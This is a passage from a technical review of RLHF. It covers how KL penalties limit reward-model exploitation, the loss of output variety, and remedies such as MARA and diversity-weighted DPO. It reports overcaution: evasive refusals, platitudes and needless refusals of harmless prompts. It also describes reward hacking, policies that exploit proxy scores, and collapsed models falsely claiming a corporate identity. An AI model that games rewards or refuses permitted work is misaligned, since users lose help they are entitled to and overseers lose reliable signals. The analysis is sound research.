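The KL penalty for the strange string is over 250 times the penalty for the extra vagueness. The reward model has to score the string about five points too high for training to favour it, whereas a lead of a tenth of a point is enough for vagueness, and reward models easily make errors of that size. A KL penalty therefore stops most bizarre exploits but barely affects an exaggerated preference for something the reference model already does often.

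The protection against strange strings depends on β. At β = 0.01, a reward lead of half a point would make the string account for half of all output. The protection is stronger when the reward has an upper limit. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, states that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal model makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before training. With such a reward and β = 0.1, the string's probability could rise only to e⁻⁴⁰.

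The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so a rare style incurs the same penalty whether it is gibberish or an excellent new way of writing. Dropping a style incurs very little penalty. For example, a policy that stops writing the distinctive answers that made up 2% of the reference model's output diverges from it by only 0.02 nats, which is a penalty of 0.002 points at β = 0.1.

Best-of-N experiments confirm that familiar text contains enough errors to cause over-optimisation. This method selects from N responses written by the starting policy, yet gold reward still rose and then fell as N increased. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a much lower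 gold score. The tornado answer is wrong, but it is grammatical English that a small model might well produce.

An exploit also incurs only a small KL penalty if it changes few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer. The penalty is summed over tokens, so collapsing the short answer adds much less to it than changing all the reasoning before the answer would. A stock opening or closing sentence that the reward model scores highly also adds little to the penalty.

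Repeating a simple pattern can add less to the KL penalty than its length suggests. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a reference policy that predicts a trusted person's behaviour by weighing every computable hypothesis, with more weight on shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the person will act normally until some new event and then follow a simple reward-seeking rule. If this takes 20 more bits to specify than acting normally throughout, its weight is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, and past data cannot rule it out. A policy that follows the rule after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the reference policy of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

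Cohen and colleagues are concerned with dangerous behaviour by advanced systems, but their reasoning may also apply to formulaic writing. After three bullet points, a language model already gives a fourth a high probability, so the KL penalty falls mainly on starting the list. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, they found that the original model tended to give simple behaviours at least some probability and that training exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

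### What a correlated proxy guarantees

A reward model can score the reference policy's responses reasonably well and still fail on others. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if its scores correlate with true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

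With k as the correlation, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/k) × (proxy gain − √((1 − k²) χ²))

Each gain is the change from the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward across the reference's responses. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus 1. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has certainly improved. The penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker, and the natural penalty is the square root of χ² rather than the KL divergence.

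In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, KL raised the score to 16.81 and chi-squared raised it to 16.94. Either penalty was much better than none, but the advantage of chi-squared over KL was small, since the KL results varied across five runs by more than the difference between the two.

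In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This replaces χ² in the penalty with χ² minus the square of the proxy gain, so the penalty applies only to movement that the proxy gain does not account for. The method improved worst-case returns in several simulated environments.

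Neither approach penalises bland errors heavily. Raising the share of vague answers from 60% to 80% gives a χ² of 0.17, while producing the strange string half the time gives about 10²¹, an even larger disparity than under KL. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the penalty for the extra vagueness disappears if the proxy's score depends only on whether an answer is vague. The assumed correlation then implies that vague answers really are better. If they aren't, that assumption is wrong, and no penalty for distance will reveal the error.

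### Whether blandness counts as over-optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues would not necessarily count "mediocre but not obviously bad outputs" from optimisation as reward hacking. Their definition requires the optimised model to perform worse than the reference model, and a model can become blander without doing so.

Suppose distinctive answers are better than bland ones by 0.1 points, but the reward model scores bland ones higher by 0.1. At β = 0.1, training raises the bland share from 60% to 80%, which lowers average quality by 0.02 points. If the same training also makes answers in both styles more accurate, adding 0.5 points to their quality, the policy still ends up 0.48 points better than the reference. It is therefore not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and true quality may still be rising. But correct scores for the two styles would have cut the bland share to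 36%, so the trained policy is blander than it needs to be.

Lambert distinguishes the technical sense of over-optimisation from the looser observation that too much RLHF makes models worse. Blandness usually fits the looser sense, and fits the technical one only if true quality includes something that blandness removes, such as novelty or how well a response suits the individual user.

Whether a higher-scoring policy is better can depend on how much each person values their favourite answer. In the earlier example, ten groups have different favourites and the same bland second choice. If a favourite is worth 20 and the bland answer 1, the reference's output is worth 1.9 on average. A policy that always gives the bland answer scores higher but is worth only 1. If a favourite is worth 5 instead, the reference's output is worth 0.55, so moving to the bland answer is an improvement. The raters'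 comparisons are the same in both cases, so an experiment based on them cannot distinguish over-optimisation from success.

A loss of variety may not lower the gold reward, because a gold model scores one response at a time. A policy that repeats one good joke can get the same average reward as a policy that tells a hundred good jokes.

### What gold-model experiments can miss

Comparing a proxy reward model with a gold model reveals only the errors they don't share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models may be substantially correlated. If raters prefer familiar wording, a gold model trained on their choices will tend to give it higher scores, and so will a proxy trained on the gold model's labels.

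In the example with the 0.1-point difference, suppose the gold model makes the same mistake as the proxy. When the bland share rises from 60% to 80%, true quality falls by 0.02 points but gold reward rises by 0.02, so the added blandness looks like an improvement in the experiment.

The riddle about holes and water shows how a gold model's scores can be misleading. Of 30,000 samples, the one with the highest proxy score describes a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this wordier answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48, though a person who knew the riddle would surely prefer the sponge. This is a single question, and gold scores are noisier for one question than on average.

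The choice of prompts can also hide blandness. Only 8 of the 128 test prompts that Aouad and colleagues used were tagged as creative writing, where variety matters most. If quality fell by 0.5 points on those eight and rose by 0.1 on the rest, the average score would still rise by about 0.06.

Replacing the gold model with another language model may not remove the shared bias. Rafailov and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgements of summaries, which may differ from readers' judgements. Human ratings avoid biases that only models have, such as the bias towards vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models but not in people. However, human ratings still reflect the raters' own preference for the familiar.

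## Evidence of blandness, lost variety and needless refusals

Language models trained on human preferences usually give less varied answers than the models they started from. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models or successive stages of training, which differ in several ways at once. Only a few experiments change the KL penalty or the reward and hold everything else fixed. Refusals are even harder to interpret because developers often write rules about when a model should refuse, and those rules shape both the training examples and the raters' choices.

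### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

In an influential early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained it using PPO, with β set to 0.05, against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries each from the supervised and RLHF models.

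They measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. The second turns each summary into a vector representing its meaning and averages the distances between pairs. The third uses another model to check how often sentences from different summaries imply or contradict one another. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike by the first two measures, but the third showed no meaningful difference. OPT, another Meta model family, showed the same trends at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

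Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, to see whether RLHF had pushed the model towards one style whatever the input. The RLHF model was again less varied, but only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model caused no such loss by the first two measures, so the reward model's scores cannot fully explain the drop. PPO may have lost variety through imperfect optimisation, or because it moved further from the supervised model, from which best-of-16 can diverge by no more than about 1.8 nats.

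Unlike in summarisation, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety when they tested existing instruction-following models from a project called AlpacaFarm. They suspected that their measures were the reason, because these suit outputs of about a sentence, while instruction-following models write much longer answers and RLHF lengthens them further. The null result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety in chat answers, and the summarisation result cannot show that RLHF reduces it there.

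### The stage at which variety falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied the answers were through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from every stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter version and sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks.

Two versions of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version continued from Think's supervised checkpoint with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in average distance in meaning between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

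| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think, probably because Think had little left. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's collapsed checkpoint and still recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader set of sources, but note that retraining a collapsed model may also have effects.

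DPO is designed to reach the same KL-penalised optimum as RLHF, so Instruct's 23-point loss is the study's closest test of the mechanism. The reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, yet Instruct lost another 37% of the pretrained model's variety on school mathematics problems during that stage. A model can evidently lose variety without a KL penalty or a learned preference score.

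Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty may help preserve variety, and cite RL-Zero as an example. But RL-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the study has no pair of runs that differ only in the penalty. RL-Zero kept much of the pretrained model's variety partly because it had changed less. A language-model judge rated its stories no better than the pretrained model's, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 50 to 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

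Other studies find the loss at different stages of training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite research in which every stage reduced variety, whereas Think regained a little in its last stage. Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

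The Olmo 3 stories show that different measures can disagree widely. Among 16 stories written from the same prompt, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and the final Think and Instruct models about 2.6. Yet Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think wrote similar stories in more varied words, so a count of repeated phrases would have shown a gain in variety. The judge preferred the final models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but it compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a model for writing similar stories across all 16 samples.

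Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only.

| Task | Share of the lost variety that remains lost among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

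On HumanEval, training mostly removed wrong programs, so the lost variety there is little cause for concern. Lost variety can't be judged this way for stories or disputed questions, where most answers are neither right nor wrong. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics. A single safe answer would be most noticeable on such questions.

### What the training examples contribute

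The number and variety of examples may explain much of what supervised fine-tuning does. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety against people, using the ratio

R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two human answers match)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as those of the people it imitates, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices. The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models, two of Google's Gemma models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model received a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys.

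Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on a small sample could first move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began closest to that level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before falling.

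On programming problems, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, where 1 is the human level. The Qwen models' programs were more varied than human programs, and the Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. The finding that supervised training can itself leave a model too varied comes from much smaller transformers trained from scratch on very little data in an artificial language.

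With enough examples, then, supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the variety of its sources. That fits the Olmo 3 results, in which examples from two models made the output less varied and a broader set partly restored the variety. None of these fine-tuning experiments involved a reward model or a KL penalty, so they do not rule out an effect of RLHF. But they make it risky to infer that RLHF caused a chat model's uniform answers.

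The lack of variety in fictional characters' names may come from the examples themselves. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models, using ordinary prompting and seven alternatives. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name. The chance would be about the same if every name were drawn at random from a list of 14 equally common names.

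The favourites included Elara and Elias, which models use far more often than human writers do. A penalty for moving away from a model of human text would discourage such names. It would preserve them only if the reference policy had already learned to overuse them during supervised fine-tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not compare training stages, but they cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pattern of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

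Turning on the models' reasoning mode did not change how concentrated the names were. Karouzos and colleagues found that stopping Think from reasoning before it answered did not restore the variety of its answers. Both results suggest that training changed the models' weights in a way that reduces variety whether or not they reason first.

### The dispute over an early example

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models began with a 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a writer who uses the name janus. The post described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, responded when asked whether bugs are real. The model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. If janus rewrote part of the reply, the model usually still ended by saying that it was up to the individual to decide.

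Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 barely changed the replies, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they departed from the template. The model also repeatedly gave a story in the style of an internet forum the same abrupt ending, and it favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. Both behaviours were hard to explain by janus's initial suspicion that the model had learned an inoffensive way to answer controversial questions and was applying it too widely.

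The post originally blamed RLHF. Later, janus added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002 but had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. People's preferences could still have shaped the model through the choice of samples, but the training used no KL-penalised reward. This well-known example of a noncommittal answer is therefore not evidence that KL-penalised training makes models bland.

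A follow-up post from 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, the original, supervised and RLHF models showed no consistent order in how evenly they spread their probabilities. The post argued that this was unsurprising because the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the original model's.

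A small divergence does guarantee that, but a large one doesn't. A theorem in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* holds for any two distributions, so it can be applied to a policy and its reference:

|C(π) − C(π_ref)| ≤ √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here C is the chance that two samples match. If the policy is 0.04 nats from the reference, their values of C can differ by at most 0.2. At 1 nat or more, the theorem gives no useful limit, because a probability can never change by more than 1. Even best-of-16 sampling can move a policy more than 1 nat from the reference.

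Commenters on the follow-up post also objected to its measure. One had found text-davinci-003's poems far more monotonous than its predecessor's, and argued that a model could have many word choices at each step and still end every story with a wedding party. The post included an attempt to compare whole completions by meaning, but the method placed similar completions far apart. The Olmo 3 stories later showed that the commenter's concern was reasonable, since they had more varied words but fewer distinct plots.

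*Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a summariser that OpenAI did train against a reward model, and deliberately over-optimised. Its summaries of almost every post followed one template, which included misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". Any sensible reference policy would assign those words a low probability. The summaries therefore had very little variety without being typical or safe.

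### Experiments that change only the penalty or the reward

Three studies trained models that differed only in β.

| Study | Training method | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | PPO on summaries | Less variety |
| Mukobi and colleagues | Repeated fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses | More variety |
| Dierking and colleagues | Exact optimisation on multiple-choice questions | Weaker default, better steering |

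Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on the summarisation task. The summaries became less varied and generally worse as β rose. The researchers had hoped that a stronger penalty would make the summaries more varied at some loss of quality.

At the exact optimum, the policy should instead approach the supervised model as β grows, and that model was more varied than the RLHF model. The result therefore points to a problem in the training process rather than a preference built into the objective. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and a configuration that works at one β may fail at another. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) varied the settings of their own PPO training over 100 runs. The loss diverged in 37% of the runs, and the reward rose in only 15%.

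SuperHF is Mukobi and colleagues' alternative to PPO. The model writes a batch of responses to a prompt, often 16, then trains on the one the reward model scores highest as if it were a human demonstration. The loss includes a penalty of β times the forward KL.

Two training runs differed only in β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0, the model reached the highest reward but gave very similar responses to different prompts. With β at 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, but the responses stayed almost as varied as those of the original LLaMA model. In a sweep of β from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, a range of values gave both high reward and varied responses. That range was wider when training began from an instruction-tuned model.

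This is good evidence that training with a penalty, rather than on the reward alone, can prevent collapse. It conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' result less directly than it may seem to, because they never tested β = 0 and used the reverse KL and a different algorithm. Neither study measured whether the surviving responses were more conventional.

Dierking and colleagues used questions with only a few permitted answers, so they could calculate the expected reward and the KL divergence exactly during training instead of estimating them from samples. A weaker penalty made their models harder to steer towards the perspective that training had disfavoured, which agrees with the formula for the optimum.

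For each of six cultural values, Dierking and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, rewarding one for each side. The default moved towards the rewarded side, even when the original model had leaned the other way, and the shift carried over to answers in the model's own words. On these questions, the penalty helped to determine the size of the shift.

None of these experiments tests the whole causal chain from raters' preferences to bland text. A proper test would start from one supervised model and use reward models that differed only in how much they favoured familiar wording. It would train policies at several values of β and measure the variety of their outputs and the likelihood a separate pretrained model assigned to them. Kirk and colleagues and Mukobi and colleagues varied β but not how much the reward model favoured familiar wording. Dierking and colleagues controlled which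 trait the reward favoured, but they chose cultural values rather than familiarity.

### Refusal and reassurance as low-risk answers

A polite refusal offends few people and suits almost any prompt. If the supervised examples contain many refusals, the reference policy will also assign them high probability, so their opening words carry little risk of a low reward or a large KL penalty. The same is true of advice to consult a professional, or a sentence telling users that their feelings are valid.

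Anthropic described this behaviour in two papers in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported that an early model had responded to harmful questions by recommending therapy or professional help, even where that was excessive. They used a KL weight of only 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary. At that weight, a divergence of 100 nats from the reference model lowers the reward by only 0.1. The penalty can hardly have pulled the model towards such advice, so the reward is the more likely cause.

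In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues traced an assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after an objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness judgements with those of a language model that followed written principles, and the resulting assistant tended to explain its objections rather than avoid the subject.

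The new reward could be over-optimised too. Models trained for too long answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", or became too harsh. The researchers rewrote some principles. They also limited the labelling model's preferences to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned step by step, because the preferences were otherwise almost always close to 0% or 100%. A 60% preference is a lead of about 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the limit stopped the labels from teaching the reward model to give one style of answer a very large lead.

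Mukobi and colleagues noticed similar behaviour in some of their collapsed models. The most common repeated outputs included apologies attached to refusals and irrelevant platitudes at the end of every response. Their training prompts included attempts to provoke harmful answers, so an apology would often have been appropriate, and a collapsed model could easily repeat it on prompts where it was not. Other collapsed models produced the false claim that they belonged to a large technology company's support team, which is much harder to describe as a safe choice.

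### Written rules, demonstrations and rewards

Needless refusals can also come from a mistake about the request. Hu and colleagues describe them as miscalibration, in which the model overestimates the chance that a harmless prompt is harmful, sometimes because it contains a word such as "kill". Such a model might refuse even if its training had never favoured refusal as a style. Hu and colleagues classify failures by what the model gets wrong and do not claim to identify the cause.

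A developer's written rules can guide the people who write demonstrations and the raters who choose between responses. They can also appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user's message. The earlier InstructGPT example shows how much the rules for raters matter, since contractors who put helpfulness first produced a model that refused too little.

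KL-penalised training can greatly amplify the effect of such a rule. Suppose the reference policy refuses a borderline but harmless request 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. The table shows the optimal policy's refusal rate when different shares of raters prefer the refusal.

| Raters who prefer the refusal | Policy's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 87% |

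If raters were given a new guideline to prefer refusal when in doubt, and 15% of them changed their choice, the refusal rate could rise from 1.5% to 87%. The guideline would make training favour refusals, but the small β would account for most of the size of the increase. Without the guideline, the same training would have made refusals rarer than under the reference policy.

Changing the system prompt can change how often a model refuses, without any training. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). They tested Meta's Llama 2 chat model with and without its original system prompt, which stressed safety. Removing that prompt cut outright refusals by more than half, with the same model weights. The number of refusals in a finished product therefore does not measure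 which responses its reward model scored highly.

Some apparent refusals are failures of understanding. Unwillingness explained only a small share of the cases where Dierking and colleagues' models failed to adopt a requested perspective. The models could no longer tell which answer matched that perspective. Further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of their lost ability to follow instructions while mostly preserving the new default.

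*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that changes the reward. Earlier training taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The new method judges the response instead, multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. A bare refusal is safe but earns little for helpfulness, so a partial answer or a safe alternative can score higher. OpenAI reported that the models became more helpful, and also safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The method also changed the supervised examples, so the improvement cannot be credited to the reward alone.

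## Ways to keep quality without the pull towards bland text

Developers can counter the pull towards bland text by changing the reward, the penalty, the preference data or the way they prompt the finished model. Many of these remedies make unusual text easier to produce, which is risky because far more unusual texts are nonsense than good.

### Raising the reward for unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues derive a remedy from the log-odds rule. At the optimum, two answers are equally probable when the less likely one scores higher by β times the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds that amount to the scores of good answers. For each batch of sampled responses, the algorithm does the following:

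1. It scores every response and counts those at or above a threshold τ as good.
2. It picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest probability under the reference policy.
3. It replaces each good response's score with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)) and leaves the other scores alone.
4. It continues with ordinary KL-penalised training.

At the optimum, the new score multiplies a good response's weight by 1/π_ref(y). This cancels the reference probability, so all good responses have the same probability. The table uses β = 0.1 and compares a bland answer with a distinctive one that is equally good.

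| Answer | Reference | Score | MARA score | Ordinary optimum | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 20% | 1 | 1 | 91% | 50% |
| Distinctive | 2% | 1 | 1.23 | 9% | 50% |
| Everything else | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0.016% | 0.009% |

MARA makes all responses above a reward threshold equally likely, but it doesn't balance styles. If 1,000 bland responses and 100 distinctive ones pass the threshold for a prompt, bland text is still 10 times as likely. A brilliant answer that passes is also no more likely than an adequate one. MARA removes typicality bias among the responses that pass, but a biased reward model can still score a distinctive answer below the threshold.

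When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the task of producing either 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored the answers.

| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
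|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO, a standard algorithm | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA produced more distinct kinds of answer than RLOO but did not restore the original model's variety in meaning. These measures also compare answers with one another, so they can't show whether the answers became less typical.

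The higher scores from the second reward model suggest that MARA did not simply exploit the first one. However, its objective offers less protection against such exploitation. At β = 0.1, a strange string with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰ needs a five-point reward lead to make up half the output, and MARA adds about 4.8 of those points once the string's score passes the threshold. A policy that starts from the reference would almost never sample the string, so limited exploration protects it rather than the penalty.

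### Correcting for how often an outcome appears

To offset the larger updates that policy-gradient training gives common outcomes, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides an outcome's reward by its current probability:

scaled reward = r(o) / p(o)

In the paper's simplified model, training without a KL penalty then reaches equilibrium when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If two good answers each scored 1 and everything else scored 0, each good answer would have a probability of 50%. A KL penalty would pull these probabilities back towards the reference.

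The practical version estimates p(o) from a group of samples. If 14 of 16 answers are bland, two are distinctive and all score 1, the scaled reward is 1.14 for each bland answer and 8 for each distinctive one. Setting a minimum for the estimated probability prevents extremely large rewards.

The paper tested the method on reasoning problems with many valid solutions, using the same KL penalty for both algorithms. The table shows the share of valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples.

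| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 61% |

These are large gains, but the method depends on knowing when two responses count as the same outcome. If all 16 stories in a group are different, each has an estimated frequency of 1/16 and all the rewards increase by the same factor. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the change. To use the method on stories, a developer would have to count those with similar plots or themes as the same outcome.

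On the causal task, the share of solutions found also varied with the settings, from 18% to 44% across group sizes of 4 to 64 and three minimum probabilities, with no steady trend. In the grid experiment described earlier, the policy now reached both destinations about equally often but still used only a few of the routes to each. A language model might similarly give varied answers in formulaic wording.

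A learned preference score creates a further difficulty because its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose two good answers score 1 and a poor one scores 0. Adding one point to each score changes their target probabilities, which are proportional to the scores, from 50%, 50% and 0% to 40%, 40% and 20%.

Assigning probability to outcomes in proportion to their scores can also favour mediocre ones. If 1,000 mediocre outcomes score 0.1 each and ten excellent ones score 1 each, the mediocre ones together receive 91% of the probability. According to the paper, extra diversity can preserve low-quality outcomes if the reward does not penalise them enough. Its reasoning experiments measure variety by counting distinct valid solutions, but they do not measure how typical those solutions are.

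### Preference pairs that favour rare good responses

Developers can instead change which responses the model learns to prefer. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They form high-scoring and low-scoring groups, each covering a chosen fraction ρ of the range of scores. They choose the most unusual response in the high group as the preferred response and the least unusual one in the low group as the rejected response. They then train the model on these pairs using DPO with β set to 0.1.

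One measure of unusualness is low probability under the model itself. Preference pairs chosen this way tend to teach the model to favour less typical text, the opposite of typicality bias, because the preferred response is often less likely than the rejected one.

When asked to invent random people, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. The number of distinct values, averaged across names, cities and occupations, was 24% of the number of valid outputs. Ordinary DPO with new responses sampled during training reduced this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54% with similar quality scores.

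For stories, each trained model supplied five keywords, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from them. The table shows the number of distinct words in the stories for each title, and the reward model's average score.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| New method, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
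| New method, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New method, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 10%, the new method regained half the variety that DPO had lost but gave up nearly half of DPO's gain in reward. It is hard to judge how much quality was lost because the same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the stories. If that model is biased towards typical text, the lower scores may exaggerate the loss. If it overrates some unusual text, the method would select that text for training, and the scores would not reveal the mistake. Lanchantin and colleagues used probability to choose responses, but they measured the variety of the new text, not how likely it is under an independent model.

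In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight that increases with how much the preferred story differs in meaning and style from other stories written for the same prompt. The weights for each prompt average 1 and the lowest is 0, so a pair contributes nothing to the loss when its preferred story is the most typical one.

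The training data came from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and readers' upvotes served as a sign of quality. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way produced stories nearly as varied as those written by people. GPT-4o wrote four stories from a prompt about a trembling new king, and all four were about self-doubt. The trained model's stories included a president unable to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage.

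Five of the researchers compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and thought it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o's. They also judged the new model's sets more varied than those from ordinary DPO, by 62% to 26%, but its lead in quality, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant.

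The model's quality score fell when there were at most four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but lost some of the gain in variety. The method also trains without a reward model, so the policy has no learned score to exploit directly, although DPO can still over-optimise. The researchers measured how much the stories differed from each other in meaning and style, which again shows how varied they are but not how typical they are.

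### Removing the reference's habits from the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for an alternative to the KL penalty that would make the policy's odds match the raters' odds, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). If R(π) is the term added to the reward, the optimum must satisfy

r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

Matching the raters also requires r = log π + constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation whose solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the solution is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference policy. In the earlier example of apples and oranges, the policy would choose apples 70% of the time, as people do, instead of 90%.

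Xiao and colleagues used this objective to train OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, and the resulting text was unreadable. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The likely cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and the reward model has learned little about most of them. If all the others had the same score, one good answer would have to score 108 points higher to be as likely as the rest combined.

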